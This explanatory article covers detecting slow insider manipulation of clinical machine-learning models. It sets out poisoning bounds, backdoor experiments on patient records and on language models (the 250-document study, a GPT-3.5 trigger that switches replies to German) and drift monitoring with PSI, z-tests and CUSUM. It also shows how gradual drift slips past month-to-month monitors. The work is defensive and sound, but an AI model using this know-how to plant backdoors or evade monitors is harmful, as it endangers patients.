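# Detecting slow, deliberate manipulation of clinical machine learning after deployment

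## Clinical models after deployment, and what counts as manipulation

A clinical model is a machine-learning system whose output informs patient care, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device. Developers fit such models to past records or images. Some models estimate a new patient's chance of having a condition, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a tumour on a scan, while others rank patients by urgency or draft notes. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). A single product can reach many hospitals. The records company Epic's current sepsis model was in 731 hospitals in August 2025, by the company's own count, which is given in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction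 Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Clinical models depend on data that many people can change. Manipulation is a deliberate change to a model's inputs or training data, intended to alter its outputs. Input manipulation changes the patient data a model receives but not the model itself. Data poisoning adds false or altered examples to the data used to train or retrain a model. Poisoning can make a model less accurate overall or for one group of patients. It can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. Hospital data change all the time for innocent reasons, so manipulation carried out in small steps over months can be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes.

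### The path of the data

Consider a hypothetical model that estimates the risk of deterioration for every patient on a hospital's general wards. It resembles eCARTv5, an early-warning score that uses demographic details, vital signs, documentation and laboratory values to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*).

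The data that clinical models use is often typed in at the bedside. For *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023) studied Oxford hospitals where nurses and healthcare assistants read blood pressure and heart rate off a machine, counted breaths by hand, and entered everything into a tablet computer on the same stand. No automated check compared the entry with the measurement. From 4.4 million sets of observations, Jackson and colleagues estimated that 11.3% of temperatures were wrong entries of 36.0 °C, probably because nobody had taken the temperature. They inferred this from the shape of the distribution, without watching staff at work, but the excess of 36.0 °C readings appeared in all four hospitals.

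Software then collects the entries and passes them to the model. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a model in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes, the system took 550 variables from the electronic health record: 335 about medication, 110 laboratory results, 103 entries from nursing charts and 2 demographic details. When a request for data failed, the system used the most recent stored values if it had any. The hypothetical ward model works the same way, and sends an alert when a patient's score passes a threshold.

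Clinicians act on some alerts, and their actions change what happens next. If an alert warns of low blood pressure, a doctor gives fluids and the patient's pressure never falls, no one can tell from the record whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem confounding by the model itself. Staff later record the outcome, and the hospital uses it to derive a label, the answer recorded as correct for that case. Labels can depend heavily on clinicians' choices. Wong and colleagues, for example, counted patients as having sepsis if they had organ dysfunction along with a suspected infection, defined as a culture order plus at least two doses of antibiotics. A change in ordering habits therefore changes the labels, even if every entry in the record is true.

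Some of these records eventually become training data for the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, matched Epic's list of inputs to their own records and trained the sepsis model on about 250,000 local patient encounters.

| Point in the path | What someone could change | Who has ordinary access | When the change takes effect |
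|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside entries and notes | Vital signs, symptoms, assessments | Nurses, assistants, doctors, documentation staff | At the next score, and again at retraining |
| Laboratory and imaging | Results, images, attached details | Laboratory staff, radiology technicians | At the next score, and again at retraining |
| Transfer to the model | Units, stored values, which field feeds which input | Hospital IT staff, vendor's engineers | At the next score |
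| Outcome records | Diagnoses, event times, registry entries | Clinicians, billing coders, registry staff | At retraining, and in any check of accuracy |
| Retraining data | Choice of cases, labels | Data analysts, research coordinators, developers | When the new version goes live |

Nobody in the table needs to break into a system. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the threat from insiders, people whose ordinary jobs give them access to the data or the model. These include radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators. Real access can be wider than job descriptions suggest. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff in one department of a Dutch hospital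 shared login details, so the name on an entry did not always identify the person who made it.

### Locked models and retrained models

A locked model gives the same output for the same inputs until its developer releases a new version. Afdideh and colleagues explain that manufacturers generally lock their devices once a regulator has authorised them, and that any later change needs controlled validation. Some manufacturers now have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises in advance so that they can update a device without a new application. The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained its locked model under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original.

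When a model is locked, poisoning and input manipulation act on different timescales. The Mass General Brigham model learned from encounters between January and May 2023, then ran unchanged from March to August 2024, scoring every adult inpatient every 15 minutes. A false blood pressure entered in April 2023 could have influenced the model throughout that later period. The same value entered in April 2024 could have altered one patient's score within 15 minutes without changing the model. Input manipulation also ends when the person stops, while the effect of poisoning lasts until someone replaces the model, and can continue after that if the altered records stay in the archive.

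The opportunity for data poisoning depends on how often a hospital retrains its models. Feng and colleagues found in 2022 that updates to clinical prediction models in practice were mostly one-off and improvised. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) still describe retraining as much less developed in medicine than in finance or retail. Infrequent retraining gives an insider fewer chances to poison a model, but it also lets altered records accumulate between updates, so gradual changes to the data can affect the model all at once when it is retrained. In laboratory experiments, a few hundred altered records have been enough to poison a model.

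### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the true answer. Statisticians write *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome, and split their joint distribution into two parts:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*)

Here P(*X*) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(*Y* | *X*) is the chance of each outcome for a patient with given inputs.

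Covariate shift is a change in P(*X*). *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its screening procedure, so that a laboratory value the model relies on becomes scarcer. Concept drift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*). Feng and colleagues imagine a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, so a given medication history predicts a different future blood pressure than before. The two often occur together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with milder illness stayed away from hospitals while high-risk admissions rose, which changed both the mix of patients and how their data related to demand for beds.

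False inputs tend to produce both kinds of drift. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal heart rate and 2% of them deteriorate, while 500 have a fast heart rate and 10% deteriorate. If someone records 100 typical patients from the fast group as normal, the share of patients with a recorded fast heart rate falls from 33% to 27%, which is covariate shift. The group recorded as normal now has 1,100 patients and 30 deteriorations, so its risk rises from 2% to 2.7%, which is concept drift. If the ward had instead admitted healthier patients, the recorded mix could have changed just as much while the risk in the normal group stayed at 2%. The change in risk therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it is only 0.7 percentage points, and the hospital can measure it only after the outcomes are known.

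### Drift, fault, gaming and sabotage

Four causes can produce similar changes in the data. Natural drift comes from real changes in patients, treatment or honest record-keeping. For instance, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* analysed intensive-care data in which US hospitals' move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international catalogue of diagnosis codes was visible. A technical fault comes from equipment or software. Ong and colleagues exported the same eye scan in three file formats, and small pixel differences made a model trace the layers of the retina correctly in only one.

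Gaming is when staff skew data for money or for a patient's benefit. It counts as manipulation only when the aim is to change a model's output. Sabotage is manipulation meant to harm patients, a hospital or confidence in the model. Drift that someone causes on purpose is adversarial drift, whatever the motive.

It is not rare for clinical staff to shade records. In a survey of 720 physicians published in 2000 and reported by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), 39% said they had at least sometimes bent reimbursement rules for patients in the previous year. Twenty-eight percent had exaggerated the severity of a condition to prevent an early discharge, 24% had changed a billing diagnosis, and 10% had recorded signs or symptoms that the patient did not have. The survey is old and relies on what physicians were willing to admit. Money is not always the motive. *Challenges to ensuring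 valid and useful waiting time monitoring* reports interviews in which staff in Swedish specialist care described adjusting their waiting-time reports whether or not their unit gained financially. Some thought they were correcting side effects of the reporting system, and a few admitted to wilful manipulation.

Suppose a doctor exaggerates a patient's breathlessness so that the ward model will raise an alert and a specialist will come sooner. This is input manipulation, even if the motive is kind. If the doctor exaggerates for an insurer and has forgotten that the model exists, it is gaming but not manipulation. The false entry is the same in both cases and has the same effect on the score and on any later retraining. A nurse who enters a normal breathing rate to silence repeated alarms has also manipulated the model, without wishing anyone harm. The temptation is understandable, since only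 about one in 25 alerts in the Philadelphia trial, which hid them from staff, preceded a critical event within the next day. A nurse who writes 36.0 °C without using the thermometer, in order to save time, has falsified a record but has not manipulated the model, and this case is closest to a fault in the recording process.

Billing is harder to judge, because recorded diagnoses can rise for legitimate reasons. Suppose a hospital's model directs extra funding to patients with more recorded diagnoses, and the billing team starts to record more of them. This is natural drift in documentation if the patients have these conditions and earlier records left them out, but it is manipulation if they do not and the team adds the codes to raise the scores.

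A current American dispute shows how hard it is to tell which of these has happened. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift toward higher-paying visit codes between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that had adopted AI scribes, programs that draft notes from a consultation. Trilliant Health considered fuller documentation the more likely reason. An analysis by the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield, reported by HLTH (2026), suggests inflated coding instead. It found that codes for anaemia after childbirth tripled between 2022 and 2025 at the hospitals where coding grew most, while transfusions barely changed. But milder anaemia seldom requires a transfusion, so more diligent recording could produce the same pattern. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) rejects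 the charge of inflated coding, attributes the rise partly to changes in coding systems and more specific reporting, and accuses large insurers of inflating codes themselves. Both sides have money at stake, and counts of codes alone cannot settle the dispute.

People can also respond to a rule without recording anything false. In October 2018, new US rules for allocating donor hearts gave priority to patients on certain temporary devices, including the balloon pump, which supports a failing heart from inside the aorta. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency candidates before and after the change, excluding those on heart-lung machines, and found that the share with a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42%. Some of the rise may reflect how the new tiers sort patients. But the patients did receive the pumps and the records were accurate, so a model trained on the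 earlier years would face genuine drift, even if some doctors chose the device with the waiting list in mind.

These cases differ in intent, which a data feed does not record. Monitoring software can detect a change in the data, but determining which of the four causes produced it requires evidence about people, machines and events.

### Why slowness matters

If the ward model's alerts halved overnight, someone would call the IT department, but during a slow decline no single day stands out as a reason to call. Monitoring can also miss a slow decline if it compares each month only with the one before. Suppose a hospital investigates any month-to-month change of more than two percentage points in the alert rate. A rate that falls from 20% of patients to 14% over a year, half a point each month, never triggers an investigation, because the reference data (the earlier data used for comparison)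 shift along with the decline. A fixed reference from the start of the year would reveal the change in the fifth month, though it would also pick up every innocent change since then.

A gradual decline also has plausible explanations other than manipulation. Feng and colleagues point out that a useful warning model will appear to lose accuracy because clinicians prevent the events it predicts. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical poisoned model that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Its errors cause no alarm because they resemble existing disparities in health care. They estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, to detect poisoning, but these figures are expert judgement, not measurements from real incidents. Formal reporting offers little help because the FDA's adverse event database collects reports of individual events,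 and Afdideh and colleagues note that gradual degradation does not count as one. Retraining can make the altered pattern permanent, because the new version treats the shifted data as normal.

Slow manipulation also has disadvantages for the manipulator, who needs access for months and risks a colleague questioning each additional false entry. It works best where the data are already changing. Dutta and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the Mass General Brigham model week by week for almost six months and detected no drift. A steady decline would be harder to pass off as normal there than in a hospital that had just replaced its scanners or coding system.

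## How small changes to data add up to a changed model

How far false records can move a model depends on how the model learns and on how strongly genuine records pull it back. Suppose, as a simple example, that hospital software keeps a running average of one measurement, updates it with each new record, and rejects any record further than *r* from that average. Someone who wants to shift the average has to use records within that distance, so they can only move it in small steps.

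### The limit on a running average

Let *c* be the distance that the average, or centre, has moved from its honest starting value, which we can set at zero. Each accepted record *x* moves the centre by (*x* − *c*)/*n*, where a larger *n* means that the model learns more slowly. Honest records vary, but their mean is zero, so on average each one pulls the centre back by *c*/*n*. A hostile record can push the centre by at most *r*/*n*, because the filter rejects anything further away. If a share *v* of the accepted records is hostile, and the filter never rejects an honest record, the expected change per record is at most

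[*v*·*r* − (1 − *v*)·*c*] / *n*

The push and the pull balance when *v*·*r* = (1 − *v*)·*c*, which gives the limit:

*c* = *v*·*r* / (1 − *v*)

Beyond this point the honest records pull harder than the hostile ones can push, so the expected displacement never exceeds it.

With *r* = 2 and *v* = 5%, the limit is 0.05 × 2 / 0.95, or about 0.11. With *v* = 50%, it is 0.5 × 2 / 0.5, or 2. If each unit stands for 10 mmHg of blood pressure, hostile records can shift the average by at most about 1 mmHg when they make up 5% of the total, and by at most 20 mmHg when they make up 50%. Increasing the share 10 times increases the maximum shift 19 times, because each extra hostile record also replaces an honest one that would have pulled the average back.

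The limit does not depend on *n* or the number of records, so a manipulator cannot raise it by continuing for longer. With *n* = 1,000 and *v* = 5%, the centre can get halfway to its limit after about 730 records and 95% of the way after about 3,150, and then hardly moves. A manipulator who cuts the hostile share to 1% to attract less attention also lowers the limit to about 0.02.

This is why it helps to cap the share of records that any one source can contribute. If each member of staff, ward or outside clinic can supply at most 5% of the accepted records, one dishonest source can shift the average by 0.11 at most. Two sources working together could shift it by 0.22, and it would take ten to supply half of the records. The cap only works if the hospital can tell the sources apart. In the Dutch department where staff shared login details, one person's entries could have counted against several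 people's caps.

### When the filter also rejects honest records

The same limit appears in the work of Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They studied software that learns the average of normal computer traffic, across many measurements at once, and flags whatever lies too far from it. For a model with a fixed memory of *n* records, they proved that the expected displacement after *i* records, under the most effective manipulation, is

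*r* × *v*/(1 − *v*) × [1 − (1 − (1 − *v*)/*n*)^*i*]

The last factor rises from zero towards one, so the result approaches the limit derived above. It is an expected value, so a single run can overshoot it, but runs vary less as the memory grows.

Without honest records there is no such limit. If every new record is hostile, the centre of a model that keeps only the latest *n* records moves by *r* × *i*/*n*, in direct proportion to the number of new records, *i*. A model that keeps every record is harder to shift. Starting from 1,000 records, moving its centre by three times *r* takes about 19,000 hostile records, compared with 3,000 for a model that keeps only the latest 1,000. But a model that keeps every record also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in patients and treatment.

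Kloft and Laskov themselves call it artificial to assume that the filter accepts every honest record. In the example with *v* = 50%, suppose honest values are spread evenly up to 2 units either side of the starting point. Once the centre has moved by 2, the filter accepts only values between 0 and 4, so it rejects half of the honest records. The rejected records are the farthest from the new centre and would have pulled it back hardest. The remaining honest records can no longer hold the centre in place, and it keeps moving past the supposed limit.

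Their remedy is to restrict the share of honest records that the filter may reject, which they call α. If rejections exceed α, the software returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning. If *v* now stands for the hostile share of incoming records, the limit becomes

*r* × [*v* + α(1 − *v*)] / [(1 − *v*)(1 − α)]

The extra term in the numerator accounts for the pull lost each time an honest record is rejected. With *r* = 2 and *v* = 5%, the limit rises from 0.105 to 0.116 when α is 0.5%, and to 0.216 when α is 5%. A hospital using this safeguard would have to check a sample of rejected records to estimate how many were honest.

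The formula predicted results well on real web traffic. For 20 kinds of malicious web request, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic for the software to accept the request as normal. They then simulated one case with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, and the manipulation failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The experiment did not use clinical data, where honest values also drift.

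### Broad, targeted and triggered changes

Most clinical models fit many parameters at once, so the limit for a running average does not carry over to them directly. It still suggests why the same number of false records can have very different effects. The effect seems to depend on the share of false records among those that a model treats as alike.

Broad degradation makes a model worse for most patients. The malicious records have to make up a substantial share of the data, because all the legitimate records dilute their effect. This damage is also the easiest to detect, because average scores or alert rates may shift, and the drop in overall accuracy can be measured once outcomes are known.

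An attacker needs fewer records to change a model's behavior for one patient group than for all patients. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 records come from one group, and 10 of those 50 are hostile. The hostile share is 1% overall but 20% within the group. If the software keeps a separate average for the group, again with *r* = 2, that average can move by 0.5, while the average over all patients moves by only 0.025. Overall accuracy measures also understate harm to a small group. If a model detects 80% of cases, and its detection rate falls to 50% in a group with one-twentieth of the cases, the overall rate falls only to 78.5%. A hospital that measures the group separately would see the drop, if the group has enough cases. A cap on sources also has to apply within the group to be much use.

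A backdoor is an extreme version of this. If honest records never contain the trigger, every training record with it is hostile, and no honest record directly contradicts the planted behaviour. This corresponds to the case without a limit in the running-average model, where the displacement depends on the number of hostile records. The comparison is only an analogy, but it fits the experimental results described below.

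Backdoors can leave ordinary accuracy untouched, even in models trained on patient records. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using 17 measurements followed over 48 hours for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III, a research database. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training data and tested three types of model. At the upper end of that range, the trigger changed the prediction as intended in 97% of cases on average. On unaltered records, the poisoned models performed about as well as models trained on clean data.

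The experimenters also had to add the trigger to a patient's measurements when the model made its prediction. A real manipulator would also need access at prediction time, unless some patients' records already contained the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that demographic markers or habits of phrasing could serve as such triggers. This kind of backdoor would be easier to find, because the harm would show up in the results for a recognisable group of patients.

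| Effect | What a hospital could see | What can still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Broad degradation | Lower overall accuracy, often a shift in scores or alert rates | Any single day, if the decline is slow |
| Shift in one patient group | Lower accuracy within that group | Overall accuracy and average scores |
| Backdoor | Wrong outputs when the trigger is present | Accuracy on all other patients, including in standard tests |

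### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. The test used general text. Earlier experiments had assumed that a manipulator controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models should be safer, because a manipulator would have to poison an enormous amount of text to reach even a small percentage.

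To test this, the team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set of training data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

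The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the change in perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was, counting a rise of more than 50 as a success. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The effect was similar in the smallest and largest models, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

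Few hospitals train a language model from scratch, but some may fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the set. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. This backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once 50 to 90 examples were poisoned, whether the full set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. But in sets of 1,000, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the experimenters made the model learn more slowly from each example.

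Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated one in a smaller open model. Those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. A hospital that did not know about a backdoor could not target its corrections so well.

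Souly and colleagues tested a few simple behaviours in models of moderate size. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and whether backdoors planted at the start would survive the full training of commercial models. They did not test clinical text or models that predict risk from vital signs and laboratory results.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough in health care

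In January 2026, Abtahi and colleagues concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI systems, whatever the size of the dataset, with success rates typically of 60% or more. They ran no experiments and based this conclusion on a table of six types of model, which lists a medical use, a range of sample counts and a cited source for each. One column describes most of the tests as laboratory benchmarks or simulations, but the medical uses listed beside them make the evidence look more clinical than it is.

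The row on language models for clinical documentation and diagnosis gives a range of 250 to 500 samples. It cites *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which trained models to classify general text as positive or negative and comments as toxic or not. Of roughly 5,000 training examples, 20 to 400 were poisoned. With 100 mislabelled examples, a model classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger phrase as positive. Poisoned examples with correct labels worked less often, 55.6% of the time with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400, but a reviewer who checked only the labels would not have caught them. Accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

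None of that text was medical, and the numbers in the row do not match the experiment. The row lists models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, but Wan and colleagues tested models of 0.77 to 11 billion. The row's model sizes and sample counts instead match the 250-document study, which Abtahi and colleagues cite elsewhere but not in this row. They also cite Wan and colleagues for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. The row describes a simulation with one malicious participant, but the cited experiments did not include federated training.

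For clinical decision support, the table gives 100 to 250 samples and cites *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The data in that paper were people's choices between two chatbot answers, used to teach a chatbot to avoid harmful replies. A reward model first learns from these choices which answers people prefer, and its scores then guide the chatbot's training. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the backdoor did not reliably reach the finished chatbot until about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. Smaller amounts were enough when training lasted longer or the backdoor covered a single topic. These results suggest that a general backdoor in the finished chatbot requires about eight times as many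 poisoned samples as the top of the table's range.

| Use named by Abtahi and colleagues | Samples in their table | What the cited work tested | Medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documentation and diagnosis | 250–500 | Sentiment and toxicity in general text (Wan and colleagues) | No |
| Clinical decision support | 100–250 | Preferences between chatbot answers (Rando and Tramèr) | No |
| Shared training across institutions | 250 | The same sentiment and toxicity text, with no federated training (Wan and colleagues) | No |
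| Radiology and pathology images, convolutional networks | 100–500 | Standard image benchmarks and "some medical imaging datasets", as Abtahi and colleagues describe it | Some, by their description |
| Medical images, vision transformers | 200–400 | General vision benchmarks, by the same description | None listed |
| Workflow and scheduling | 150–300 | Simulated environments, by the same description | None listed |

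The row on vision transformers, a type of image model, cites a work from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers under that name. A note to the table points to ten more works in a supplement but does not link them to particular rows.

Abtahi and colleagues also offer a reason why the number of poisoned samples should matter more than their share of the training data. Models usually train on the same data three to five times, so 250 samples give a model 750 to 1,250 exposures. Repetition may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the models trained on each example only once, and the number still mattered far more than the share.

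Abtahi and colleagues label their attack scenarios as hypothetical and rate their confidence in each. A high rating requires direct support from experiments relevant to health care, and none of the eight scenarios receives one. Other writers can drop such qualifications when they repeat figures like these. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite Wan and colleagues' figure of 100 examples in a discussion of clinical risk without mentioning that the text was not medical.

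There is less direct evidence from medical data, but it does not contradict the general finding. Joe and colleagues poisoned 1% to 5% of their dataset, or roughly 200 to 1,000 patients, which overlaps with the claimed range. They did not vary the size of the dataset, so their result cannot show whether poisoning the same number of patients would work in a much larger one. Another experiment put medical misinformation in a language model's training text, but it used no trigger and measured harmful answers in general.

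A hospital planning its defences against backdoors can therefore reasonably assume that a few hundred records are enough to plant one, although this threshold has not been measured for clinical models. The assumption does not apply to broad degradation, which depends more on the share of hostile records. This difference affects how a hospital should set its caps. Among the 250,000 encounters behind the Mass General Brigham sepsis model, a cap of 1% per source would tightly limit how far one source could shift an average, but it would still allow that source 2,500 records, more than any of these experiments needed to plant a backdoor.

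## Monitoring the data going in and the predictions coming out

A hospital may wait weeks or months to learn whether a prediction was right, but it has the inputs and the prediction immediately. A drift monitor is software that compares recent inputs or predictions with earlier ones and raises an alert when they differ by more than chance would explain. Much of this practice comes from banking, where a lender can wait 12 months to find out which borrowers default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks meanwhile check whether their current customers still resemble the customers whose records were used to build the credit model. It also warns that such a check does not identify the reason for a change or measure its effect on the predictions.

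This kind of monitoring has caught a real shift in the data going into a clinical model in use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that predicts which chronic patients will need hospital care so that nurses can follow them up first. In mid-2023, the monitor detected a shift in one input, the latest blood test result for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Clalit then reran the model with and without a correction for the shifted values. This input had little influence on the model's predictions, but a similar shift in a more important one could have changed patients' scores.

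### From reference data to an alert

The hypothetical ward model scores 2,000 patients a month and normally flags 200 of them (10%). The hospital wants to know if the flag rate changes.

The hospital first has to choose reference data. A fixed reference, such as the 24,000 patients scored in the year before monitoring began, stays the same. A full year is convenient because it includes every season. With a moving reference, the hospital compares each month with the previous month or the previous three. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used both kinds on e-commerce data and notes that the fixed kind needs much less computing.

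Drift at one site can be easier to detect when the reference contains only that site's data. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of four sites that shared one model, with artificial drift added to the model's predictions. A single monitor that pooled the sites detected 55% of the drifting batches. Separate monitors, each comparing a site with its own earlier data, detected 86%, but they also raised false alerts on 14% of the batches without drift, compared with 7% for the pooled monitor. The exact percentages are unreliable because the test data covered only 300 patients, 18 of them at one site. The direction of the result makes sense, though, because pooling dilutes a change at one site with data from the others.

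Next, the monitor summarises the current data. For the ward model, the summary can be the share of patients flagged, the share of scores in each of ten bands, or the average of each laboratory value. An X-ray has too many pixels to compare one by one, so a neural network first reduces each image to a few hundred numbers.

The monitor then calculates a distance between the two summaries. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor alerts someone who can investigate. A lower threshold catches smaller changes but produces more false alerts, and staff who receive too many will stop reading them.

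### Two ways to measure the distance

The most widely used distance in banking is the population stability index (PSI). If *Q* is the share of the reference data in a given category and *P* is the share of the current data, then

PSI = Σ (*P* − *Q*) × ln(*P* / *Q*)

where the sum runs over all the categories. It is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose the ward model's flag rate has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. The flagged patients contribute (0.076 − 0.100) × ln(0.76), or 0.0066, and the others contribute (0.924 − 0.900) × ln(1.027), or 0.0006. The PSI is about 0.007.

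By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 calls for action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical data, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. Under either version, a model that stopped flagging almost a quarter of the patients it used to flag would count as having changed little. If the flagging rate kept falling by 0.2 percentage points a month, the PSI would not reach 0.10 until month 37, when the model would be flagging 2.6% of patients.

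Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of patients and categories. With *n* reference patients, *m* current patients and *r* categories, the quantity

*n* × *m* / (*n* + *m*) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. For the ward model, with 24,000 reference patients and 2,000 current ones, it comes to 13.3. Chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the fall that the rule of thumb dismissed is clear evidence of a change.

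The rule fails in the opposite direction for small groups. With 40 patients a month, a reference of 480, and scores divided into ten bands, the same formula gives an average PSI of about 0.24 without any drift, close to the action threshold. This approximation is rough with only four patients per band, and an empty band makes the PSI infinite. Even so, no fixed cut-off could suit both large and small groups.

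A two-sample test asks directly how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For a flag rate, the hospital can calculate

*z* = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)]

where *p*₀ is the rate in the reference data and *p*₁ is the current rate. If nothing has changed, *z* falls outside the range from −3 to 3 about once in 370 checks. To compare whole distributions of scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

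*D* = max |*F*₀(*x*) − *F*₁(*x*)|

Here *F*₀(*x*) and *F*₁(*x*) are the shares of reference and current scores that are no higher than *x*. With large samples, these tests can signal changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a group that grows from 50% to 50.5% of 100,000 customers. The test gives a probability of 0.15% that chance alone would produce such a difference, so it signals a change, although hardly anyone would act on it. A hospital therefore needs to decide how large a change matters as well as how sure it wants to be that the change is real.

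### A slow decline measured four ways

Suppose someone alters the ward model's inputs so that its flag rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, from 10% to 7.6% after a year. Each month the model flags four fewer patients than the month before.

Comparing each month's flag rate with the previous month's gives a *z* of about 0.2 every time. Comparing it with the mean of the previous three months gives a *z* of a little over 0.5, which barely grows after that because the reference falls as fast as the flag rate. The difference accumulates only against the fixed reference of 24,000 patients, where *z* reaches 3.4 in month 12.

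| Month | Flag rate | *z* against last month | *z* against previous three months | *z* against fixed reference | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 8.8% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 8.6% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.05 (alert) |
| 9 | 8.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| 11 | 7.8% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 (alert) | 14.4 |
| 12 | 7.6% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 17.5 |

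The last column comes from a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, a type of control chart that adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. Let *d* be the amount by which a month's flag rate falls short of 10%, in standard deviations. For 2,000 patients, one standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or 0.67 percentage points. Each month the hospital updates the sum:

*C*(this month) = max[0, *C*(last month) + *d* − *k*]

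The allowance *k* absorbs ordinary variation, and the sum cannot fall below zero, so a run of good months does not hide a later decline. The hospital investigates when *C* exceeds a limit, *h*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting *k* at half the shift to be detected quickly. It uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and a second sum to detect shifts in the other direction.

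With these settings, the CUSUM gives an alert in month 7, four months before the fixed comparison passes *z* = 3. By month 7 the model has failed to flag 112 patients whom it would once have flagged, compared with 264 by month 11. These figures assume a perfectly smooth decline. In practice, chance would make either alert some months earlier or later.

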